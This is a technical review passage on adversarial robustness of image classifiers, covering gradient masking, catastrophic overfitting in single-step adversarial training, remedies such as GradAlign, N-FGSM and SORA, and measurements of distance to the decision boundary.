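Tramèr and colleagues describe their finding as gradient masking, which can have quite different causes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read voting ballots. Some of these networks were so confident in their answers that numerical rounding turned their gradients into exact zeros, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. A modified loss function solved the problem. In the single-step-trained Inception v3, the gradient is larger than normal but points in the wrong direction.

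An evaluator can detect masking by testing transferred perturbations. An attacker who has the parameters can do everything that an attacker without them can do, including copying a perturbation from Inception v4, so white-box attacks should be at least as strong as black-box ones. But on the trained Inception v3, a single step using the network's own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations from Inception v4 produced 36.3% and the strongest of 20 transferred attacks produced 40.8%. The white-box single step had missed errors that the transferred attacks caused. These results also undermined the optimism about defending against black-box attackers, who needed only a single step on a different model.

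Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with five networks trained on FGSM at a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. For four of them, adding a random step to FGSM raised the error rate, in one case from 4.3% to 40.6%. The fifth had a layer that blanks out random pixels during training, and its error rate barely changed, from 11.6% to 11.1%. The network that went from 4.3% to 40.6% had the same design without that layer. Blanking pixels varies the perturbations used in training, which probably makes it harder for the network to learn a surface that defeats one particular attack. But the layer helped the other designs only slightly.

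### Training on the randomised attack

Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on the randomised single-step attack using MNIST. After 100 passes through the data, it scored over 90% against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. This suggests that the defect is more than a small irregularity at each clean image, which the training should have removed. The network had learned to handle the randomised attack in much the same way as earlier networks had handled the original one. Random starts do not rule out this degenerate solution, because the attack still depends on a single gradient from the network being trained.

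That 18.0% comes from one training run, and results vary widely between runs. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and got a mean robust accuracy of 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. When they drew the starting point uniformly from the whole box and took a full-size gradient step, the mean rose to 86.2% and the standard deviation fell to 0.75 points. Changing only the starting point gave 72.9%, while changing only the step size gave 26.5%, so most of the improvement came from the starting point.

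Wong and colleagues attribute the original failure to the limited set of perturbations in training. In Tramèr's version, each pixel changes by either 0 or the full $\epsilon$, so the network is never trained on values in between and may be robust only at those two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 and rejected it. They ran PGD during training but pushed each result to a corner of the box, which removed all intermediate values. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners was enough when a multi-step search chose them. The success of the uniform start on MNIST still shows that a network trained with a single-step attack need not end up in the degenerate solution, and later single-step methods build on this.

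### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the perturbed images come from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. For each batch, the procedure picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones and computes single-step perturbations on it. The network in training cannot weaken the fixed networks' perturbations by reshaping its own loss surface, so it has to learn to classify those images correctly.

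This restored much of the gradient's usefulness for attacks. With three fixed networks as extra sources, the single step on Inception v3 reached 18% of the highest loss found, compared with 19% for the normal network and 7% after plain single-step training. Two gradient steps were again stronger than a random step followed by one gradient step. The worst error rate over the 20 transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for an Inception ResNet v2 with two fixed sources. However, the clean error rate of Inception v3 rose from 22.0% to 24.2%.

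White-box robustness did not improve. The error rate under one gradient step rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, partly because the network had trained on fewer of its own perturbations. Error rates under the randomised and multi-step attacks stayed about the same. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) measured white-box accuracy as the worst result across eight attacks, including multi-step ones. An ensemble-trained Inception v3 was 1.3% accurate, compared with 0.7% for normal training and 1.5% for Kurakin's single-step-trained network.

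Later attacks also reduced the black-box gains. Kannan and colleagues computed perturbations on a network trained against multi-step attacks, and these cut the ensemble-trained network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. In a note from April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a later transfer attack had reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy. They add that multi-step training had by then been scaled to ImageNet and superseded their method.

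Ensemble training made the gradient at the clean image about as informative as a normal network's, but left the network about as vulnerable as one. Removing gradient masking therefore makes errors easier to find without removing them. Single-step results tend to mix up how informative the gradient is with how vulnerable the network is.

### How far the errors lie in other directions

Many of the errors in the single-step-trained Inception v3 lie away from the gradient direction. The multi-step attack found them with perturbations almost perpendicular to the single step, and directions from Inception v4 led to errors that did not appear along the network's own gradient. Single-step accuracy was also much the same at every tested distance along the gradient line, so overshooting probably does not explain most of the gap.

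However, the normal network also made these errors without single-step training. Its accuracy under the multi-step attack at a budget of 16 was 0.7%, and single-step training raised this only to 1.5%. Accuracy along the gradient direction rose much more, from 29.5% to 73.9%. The simplest reading is that training removed errors along the gradient direction and left most of the others in place. These results do not show that the loss became rougher in other directions, because Tramèr and colleagues measured how badly the single step performed and did not estimate the input Hessian or compare curvature across a set of directions.

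With the randomised attack, a single gradient was enough to find an error for most images once the attacker had moved away from the clean image. A direction that looks unrelated to the gradient at $x$ may therefore be close to the gradient at a nearby point. The cause may be a small bump at each clean image in an otherwise fairly smooth loss. If so, the problem would be roughness at a very small scale, and a "non-gradient" direction would be little more than one that differs from a single misleading gradient.

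Finally, the paper describes sharp curvature of the "decision surface", but its evidence is about the curvature of the loss around clean images. The network classifies most of these images correctly, so most do not lie on the decision boundary, and the plots do not show how the boundary bends. The study comes closer to testing many directions when it counts mutually orthogonal perturbations that cause errors around the same image, but the count locates errors without measuring how the surface curves between them.

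## Sudden loss of multi-step robustness during single-step training

Tramèr and colleagues studied networks that had finished training, so they could not tell whether those networks had ever resisted multi-step attacks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and colleagues also measured robustness during training. They found that a network trained with a single-step attack can become robust to PGD and then suddenly lose that robustness, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

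### How the collapse came to light

Wong and colleagues developed fast adversarial training to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. It uses a single-step attack from a random start and clips the perturbation to the allowed range. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods for a perturbation budget of 8/255, then attacked each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

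| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% | 9 |
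| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Two of the runs ended with no robustness to PGD, although their clean accuracy was as high as that of the others. Stopping those runs early gave about 40% robust accuracy, so both networks had been fairly robust before they collapsed. Their clean accuracy, however, had reached only 71% by then.

Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training data and badly on new data. In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the single-step attack used in training, and its PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images.

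Single-step training can produce genuine robustness when no collapse occurs. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks and tested them with an exact solver, which covers every perturbation up to a given size. They proved that no perturbation up to 0.1 could fool the single-step-trained network on 96.8% of test images, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained one.

Pan later timed the collapse by saving a network's weights every 25 batches during plain FGSM training. Most of the fall in PGD accuracy happened within about 75 batches, but some images failed earlier. Of those that the network had at first classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The early failures tended to be images whose correct class scored only slightly higher than the next class. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network.

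### Errors at less than full step size

Kim and colleagues trace the collapse to the length of the step. Training checks only the end of the step, so errors can develop along the way. Their measure of such errors, called distortion, uses two sets of images. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the predicted class and $s$ for the sign of the loss gradient at the clean image. Then

$$S_D = \{x : \hat{y}(x + k\epsilon s) \ne y \text{ for some } 0 < k < 1\},$$

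$$S_N = \{x : \hat{y}(x) = y \text{ and } \hat{y}(x + \epsilon s) = y\}.$$

The distortion is the share of images classified correctly at both ends of the step ($S_N$) that have an error somewhere between ($S_D$):

$$d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}.$$

Suppose a classifier is wrong between 0.4 and 0.8 of the full FGSM step and right everywhere else on the line. As in the earlier example of overshooting, FGSM misses these errors with a full step but finds them with a half step. Further training with the full step does little to remove them, because the loss there is already low.

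Kim and colleagues tracked distortion on the CIFAR-10 training images over 200 epochs (passes through the data) of fast adversarial training. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. Between epochs 45 and 72 the distortion disappeared and PGD accuracy recovered. After epoch 72 the network collapsed again and never regained its robustness. This repeated match between distortion and PGD accuracy is stronger evidence of a link than a single coincidence would be.

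They also looked at one collapse batch by batch. As PGD accuracy fell, PGD's perturbations became smaller on average, so they ended further inside the box, where a full-size step never lands. The squared length of the loss gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value.

Their remedy changes the step size but keeps the direction. After computing the usual single-step perturbation, they divide it into $c$ equal parts and run the classifier at each division. They train on the nearest misclassified point, or on the full perturbation if there is none. In the example above, $c = 2$ is enough, since it tests 0.5 and 1.0. Even $c = 4$ would miss an error that occurs only between 0.05 and 0.2. The checks need no extra gradients, so they add little time.

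| Training method, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | 50-step PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| The same with three checkpoints | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 3.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 11.1 |

On the training images, the network trained with checkpoints reached nearly 100% accuracy under seven-step PGD and showed no distortion. Kim and colleagues conclude that single-step training fails because the decision boundary becomes distorted, not because of the attack's direction.

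Checkpoints might help simply by making the perturbations shorter on average. To test this, the average perturbation size with checkpoints was recorded in each epoch and used as the budget for fast adversarial training. The model still lost its robustness to multi-step attacks. Shortening every perturbation equally was therefore not enough, so the benefit must come from which perturbations the checkpoints shorten.

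### Gradients that stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked at how the gradient varies around an image. They define gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\big].$$

$A$ is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Random displacements are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so $A$ tests the loss away from the line on which distortion is defined.

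In the CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255, robustness to PGD collapsed around epoch 23. PGD accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the typical angle between the two gradients grew from about 18° to about 87° within one epoch. Until then, FGSM had approximated PGD well, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% higher than the average FGSM loss.

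A tiny network shows how this can happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters at a budget of 10/255, and its multi-step robustness collapsed after about six epochs. One of the filters had become an edge detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the filter responds weakly to a clean image. Random noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, and the filter amplifies the differences.

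The gradient changes because of the ReLU that follows the filter, which blocks negative outputs. Only the positions that get through contribute to the gradient. On a clean image most of the edge detector's outputs were negative, but noise made nearly half of them positive. If all positions have equal weight, the cosine between the two gradients is

$$\frac{\text{positions active at both points}}{\sqrt{(\text{positions active at } x) \times (\text{positions active at } x + \eta)}}.$$

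If 10 of 1,000 positions are active on the clean image and 500 are active after the noise (including the original 10), the alignment is $10/\sqrt{10 \times 500} \approx 0.14$. The noise has added so many new terms to the gradient that the old ones barely affect its direction. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the edge detector to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in deep networks, so the mechanism remains a plausible guess there.

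Their analysis also helps explain why single-step training works at first. They proved that a wide one-layer network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and their deep network began at 0.85. FGSM is therefore a good attack at first and becomes a bad one only after training has changed the weights enough.

### Why random starts only delay the collapse

Random starts shorten the perturbation, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated by how much. For a uniform start, a step of size $\alpha$ and clipping to the box, the average Euclidean length is at most

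$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}},$$

and very close to this value for images. With $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, the step that Wong and colleagues recommend, the result is $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ it is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, the full length of an FGSM perturbation, because a step that long reaches a corner of the box from any starting point. This fits the collapse of the random-start run with a step of 16/255.

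Shorter perturbations only raise the budget at which robustness collapses. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6/255, and random starts extended the limit to 9/255. At 10/255, random-start training ended with 0% robust accuracy. In one set of ImageNet runs at 6/255, random-start training collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so chance may explain this reversal.

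### Penalising disagreement between gradients

If misaligned gradients cause the collapse, keeping them aligned should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add $\lambda(1 - A)$ to the FGSM training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and call the method GradAlign. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as FGSM training. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, for networks that completed training and were attacked at the same budget used in training.

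| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, clean accuracy was only 23%, too low for the network to be of practical use. The two-step result at 16/255 is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Computing a second gradient therefore moves the collapse to larger budgets but does not rule it out, and GradAlign helps there too.

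Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried taking the second gradient at the FGSM point instead of at a random point, and the result was much the same. Aligning gradients along the step or in random directions seems to have similar effects on training, so we can't tell from GradAlign's success alone where the harmful errors were.

### Testing the two explanations against each other

Distortion and misalignment overlap. If a two-class model classifies both ends of a line correctly but misclassifies the middle, the loss must rise and then fall along the line, so the gradient's component along the step must change sign. This cannot happen if the gradient is the same throughout the box, so perfect alignment rules out distortion. But the gradient can also turn sideways while the loss keeps rising along the original step, in which case the errors lie off the line and distortion is zero. GradAlign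 should prevent both kinds of error.

Experiments that change only the direction or only the length of the perturbation are more informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD perturbations pushed to the corners of the box, so every perturbation was full-size, yet the network did not collapse. The checkpoint method keeps the direction given by a single gradient and varies the length, which also prevents the collapse on CIFAR-10. These results suggest that the collapse requires both a full-size step and a direction chosen from a single gradient.

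On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the evidence at first seems to favour step size. Kim and colleagues trained a network with GradAlign, and it collapsed at epoch 67. By epoch 89 its distortion had dropped to 0%, but PGD accuracy stayed near zero. They conclude that alignment is not the fundamental cure, because the network could not recover even though alignment was working properly. The checkpoint method avoided the collapse and reached 7.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 10.3% for training with two-step PGD.

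However, this network had zero distortion and zero robustness, so distortion cannot explain why it stayed vulnerable. By the end of training, its accuracy was only 3.8% under FGSM, compared with 47.6% on clean images. Both attacks succeeded, as they do against a linear classifier whose boundary passes close to the data. Distortion counts only images that are still classified correctly after the full step, and there were hardly any. The network had a smoother loss but no robustness, which is a different failure from resisting single-step attacks but not multi-step ones.

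Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, tested whether gradient alignment is needed to prevent the collapse. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. With GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robustness to ten-step PGD never declined. Without GradAlign, robustness kept rising for a while after alignment had fallen considerably, then dropped, and eventually recovered even though alignment was almost zero. They conclude that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

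This result weakens the claim that misalignment by itself causes the collapse, but it comes from a network far smaller and less accurate than those in the other studies. The evaluation also used ten-step PGD, which relies on gradients and is more likely to miss adversarial examples when gradients at nearby points disagree. Some of the recovered robustness could therefore be gradient masking, and a stronger attack would be needed to find out.

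During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of each step, which they call PertAlign. Both PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825. The share of examples whose loss was lower at the end of the step than at the start changed later than the two cosines. This suggests that gradients turn before the loss along the step reverses. But the order may partly reflect how sensitive each measure is, because a cosine changes with even a slight bend, whereas an example counts toward the share only once its loss drops below its starting value.

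Collapsed networks make errors along the gradient direction itself. Teymourian and colleagues tested one whose FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, a pattern they call epsilon overfitting. It is less clear how many of PGD's successes depend on such errors, because PGD does not stop at the first error it reaches and can end far from the gradient direction even when there is an error along it.

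### Training with stronger noise

GradAlign is slow because it compares two gradients explicitly. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that strong random noise has a similar effect at the cost of ordinary single-step training. Their method, N-FGSM, first moves each pixel by a random amount of up to twice the budget and then takes a full FGSM step from there:

$$x' = x + \eta, \quad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon],$$

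$$x_{\text{train}} = x' + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)\big).$$

Unlike fast adversarial training, N-FGSM does not clip the perturbed image to the box around the clean image, so a pixel can move by up to $3\epsilon$. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping removes part of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation closer to noise, which lowered robust accuracy. They treat the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image, and centre the attack on the noisy image.

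N-FGSM does not collapse in settings where the random-start training of Wong and colleagues does, even though its perturbations are longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help only by shortening the perturbation. If the gradient's signs are independent of the noise, the mean squared change per pixel in N-FGSM is $(2\epsilon)^2/3 + \epsilon^2 = 7\epsilon^2/3$, which makes the perturbation about 1.53 times as long as an FGSM one. For a budget of 8/255, that is roughly 12/255 per pixel, compared with about 7/255 for Wong and colleagues' method.

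Nor does it work by trying many step sizes along the gradient. Under the same assumption, the average movement in the direction of the gradient's signs is

$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_i s_i \eta_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the sign for pixel $i$. The second term averages over 3,072 independent values on CIFAR-10, so its standard deviation is only about $0.02\epsilon$. Every training image moves almost exactly $\epsilon$ along the step's direction, and the noise adds a large displacement perpendicular to it. Because the noise is new each time, the network sees gradients from many points around each image. The success of N-FGSM is therefore some of the best evidence in this dispute that training in non-gradient directions matters. Plots of the loss surface by de Jorge and colleagues support this reading: they show distortion after FGSM and random-start training but not after N-FGSM or GradAlign.

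de Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM matches or exceeds GradAlign across a wide range of budgets on three datasets while running three times as fast. The amount of noise is important, since weaker noise without clipping still led to collapse in some settings. In the same experiments, random-start training already failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a budget at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it still worked. The checkpoint method of Kim and colleagues did not avoid the collapse in every setting either, which suggests that checking points on one line is a less reliable protection than training on perturbations spread around it.

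Adding noise also has limits. Teymourian and colleagues trained on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. N-FGSM ended with 1.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four strong attacks. They tried tuning the existing methods but found no settings that worked well on PathMNIST without greatly reducing performance on other datasets.

### Other accounts of the cause

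*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that, even before the collapse, the loss on a few training examples falls during the attack. The first signs of the collapse therefore again appear along the step. The paper proposes penalizing how these "abnormal" examples vary, to stop the distortion while it is still slight. The penalty did not prevent a collapse on PathMNIST, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9%, the same as for N-FGSM.

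*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that during the collapse, the network almost completely lost the features it had been using for several classes at once. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern planted in training data that makes a network give a chosen answer. In this account, the network learns to recognise the single-step perturbation and respond to it, much as Kurakin and colleagues suspected in label leaking. Neither account directly conflicts with the geometric ones, because a network that reacts to one particular pattern can also have a distorted loss around the image.

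Most training setups already keep a running average of recent weights. Pan found that when PGD accuracy collapsed with the current weights, it stayed at 44–46% with the averaged weights. The average changes slowly, so a sudden drift takes longer to affect it. This suggests a repair that takes little compute, which is to replace the current weights with the average if PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 percentage points below its best value.

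The repair needs a robust average to return to. It failed for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted as well, so Pan combines it with penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and perturbed images. These penalties in effect make the network flatter along the training perturbation. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with the penalties alone collapsed, and none of the four runs that added resets did. Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to show that the collapse is rare. One run also collapsed on the test set while PGD accuracy on held-out images stayed high, so the warning signal is not completely reliable.

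### What works now

Pan compares these methods under AutoAttack, using results from a common benchmark. All the networks are variants of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the perturbation budget is always 8/255. The benchmark keeps the weights that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so it scores a run that collapses on its weights from before the collapse.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
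|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Checkpoints along the step | 38.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| Score penalties with weight resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

At this budget, the best single-step method equals multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in about half the training time. PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison, since averaging alone adds six points to PGD's result on CIFAR-10. The resets never took effect on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. The gain there came from the score penalties, whose strength Pan tuned for each dataset.

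The checkpoint method is barely better than FGSM on CIFAR-10 and worse on Tiny ImageNet. Changing the step size while keeping the direction can prevent a collapse, but it has not produced the most robust networks. GradAlign and N-FGSM, which both use the loss at randomly displaced points, score about 10 points higher on CIFAR-10.

Step size matters more on some datasets than on others. Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA, which combines a random start with a step size based on the curvature of the loss along the step. It estimates this curvature from gradients that training already computes and applies the result to the next batch, which adds negligible computation. For each pixel, SORA then draws a random step between zero and the estimated best size. On CIFAR-10, the estimate stayed at its upper limit for almost all of training, so adapting it made little difference. On PathMNIST, SORA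 kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size on PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random draw for each pixel lowered accuracy only to 45.4%. So on a dataset where noise fails, choosing the right step size along the gradient direction can be decisive, while varying it across pixels adds almost nothing. This is the strongest evidence for the step-size explanation, though PathMNIST images are of a different kind from the photographs on which N-FGSM does well.

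SORA has also been tested on the broadest range of architectures. Teymourian and colleagues applied it with the same settings to several residual networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and report that it consistently prevented the collapse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and 0.0% for FGSM.

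Single-step training remains harder at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign avoids the collapse, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that its accuracy was 28.9% under PGD and only 20.6% under AutoAttack. Even under PGD, it was about four points less accurate than ten-step training. Preventing catastrophic overfitting at this budget therefore makes single-step training usable, but still less robust than multi-step training.

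## How near the boundary is in many directions

Training experiments give only indirect evidence of where a network's errors lie. A more direct method is to measure the distance from an image to the decision boundary in many directions. The results depend heavily on which directions are chosen, because random directions almost never pass near the closest error, and directions built from the gradient are unreliable when the gradient is misleading.

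### Random directions and the square-root rule

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi and colleagues calculate how much larger a perturbation an attacker needs when searching only part of the input space. They pick a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space and look for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the label. The attacker can only move forwards or backwards along one random line when $m = 1$, but can move in any direction when $m = d$, including the one in which the boundary is nearest.

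For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the shortest route to the boundary has length $|F(x)| / \|w\|_2$. An attacker confined to a subspace $S$ can use only the part of $w$ that lies in $S$, written $P_S w$, so the shortest route there has length $|F(x)| / \|P_S w\|_2$. A random subspace contains on average a share $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, which gives

$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \; \|r^*\|_2,$$

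where $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation overall and $r_S$ the shortest in the subspace. The next table works this out for CIFAR-10, where $d = 3072$. The last two columns are multiples of the shortest distance $\|r^*\|_2$.

| Dimensions searched | Share of the input space | Distance to the boundary | Radius of curvature that the proof requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 55 | 17 million |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18 | 7,600 |
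| 31 | 1% | 10 | 1,200 |
| 307 | 10% | 3.2 | 62 |
| 768 | 25% | 2.0 | 23 |

An attacker who can search 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to notice. Along a single random line, the distance to the boundary is usually much larger and varies a great deal. For a linear classifier with two classes, half of all random lines reach the boundary at more than 82 times the shortest distance, and fewer than one in 30 million reach it within ten times. The distance varies less as the subspace grows. For subspaces of about 250 dimensions or more, the bounds that Fawzi and colleagues prove for linear classifiers are within about 15% of the square-root rule.

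The last column of the table concerns classifiers that are not linear. A boundary with curvature $\kappa$ drifts away from its tangent plane by about $\kappa s^2 / 2$ over a sideways distance $s$. In a random subspace, the attacker travels almost entirely sideways, over a distance of about $\sqrt{d/m}\,\|r^*\|_2$. The drift is then small compared with $\|r^*\|_2$ only if

$$\kappa \, \|r^*\|_2 \, \frac{d}{m}$$

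is small. The theorem requires this product to be below 0.2, divided by a further factor that is close to 1 for large subspaces and over 1,000 for a single line (when the bounds for one pair of classes must hold with 80% probability). It also uses a strict definition of curvature, which is one over the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it, taken at the worst point. For one random line, that radius must be about 17 million times the distance from the image to the boundary. Nobody could check such a condition on a deep network, so the case for the rule there rests on measurements.

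### How well trained networks follow the rule

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four normally trained networks. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, searched it with a method similar to DeepFool and compared the distance to the boundary with the predicted distance. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the measured distance was on average 1.05 times the predicted one on MNIST, 1.10 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 times for both ImageNet networks.

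They take this close fit as a sign that the boundaries bend little. Two-dimensional slices support this interpretation, since the boundary looked almost straight in them except where the boundaries of different classes meet. But each slice contained the worst-case direction and one random direction. A boundary that bends sharply along only a few directions would look just as straight in most such slices, and a random subspace would contain very little of those directions.

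The subspace need not be strictly random. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, a subspace with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. The resulting perturbation changed the classifier's answer, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

The rule takes a different form in the maximum norm. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted PGD to random subspaces and counted how often it succeeded. For a budget $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, with $p > 1$, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

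$$\epsilon \left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

In the Euclidean norm, $q = 2$, which gives the square root again. In the maximum norm, $q = 1$, so an attacker who can change only a quarter of the pixel values needs four times the budget, rather than twice as in the Euclidean norm. In a linear classifier, this is because each pixel value the attacker can change adds $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the effect, so a random quarter of the values supplies about a quarter of the total. With a maximum-norm budget, the attack's success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

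Godfrey and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and took it as support for the view that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. All three networks were trained normally. A network trained with single-step attacks might not follow the same curve if its gradient misleads attacks, because PGD in a subspace also starts from that gradient.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) explains why attacks limited to a small subspace can succeed, by proving lower bounds on their success rate for smooth two-class models. The bounds depend on how much of the model's gradient lies in the subspace, and on the score at each image divided by the length of the gradient there. A random $k$-dimensional subspace captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length. An attacker who knows which directions recur in the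 gradients of many images can capture much more with the same $k$. Even random choices can be enough. The paper cites an attack called SimBA, which changes as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

The share of noisy copies of an input that a model misclassifies can also show how near the boundary is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that for a linear model, this error rate determines the distance exactly. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because a normally distributed variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies would be about 5.5 from the original image, 24 times as far as the boundary. Most measurements on neural networks were close to this linear prediction.

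This method works only if the error rate is high enough to measure. The linear classifier described earlier, whose boundary was 0.54 from the image, would misclassify only about one in 30 million copies with the same level of noise.

### Random lines before and after multi-step training

*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) compared normally trained networks with multi-step-trained ones and found that the worst-case distance to the boundary and the distance along random lines do not always increase together. They would if the boundary were always flat, because the distance along random lines would then be a scaled-up version of the worst-case distance.

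They measured distance as a root mean square, which is the Euclidean distance divided by $\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, they followed 1,000 random orthogonal directions from each image and checked the predicted class every 2 units on the 0–255 scale. On MNIST, they followed 784 orthogonal directions, one for each input dimension, forwards and backwards. They checked these 1,568 directions every 0.02 units on a 0–1 scale. For each image, they recorded the smallest and the median distance.

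Multi-step training moved the boundary farther from clean images on CIFAR-10 but nearer on MNIST. The distances that He and colleagues report for Carlini and Wagner's attack approximate the worst case, because the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The average distance rose on both datasets, from 0.824 to 3.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.0732 to 0.0879 on MNIST.

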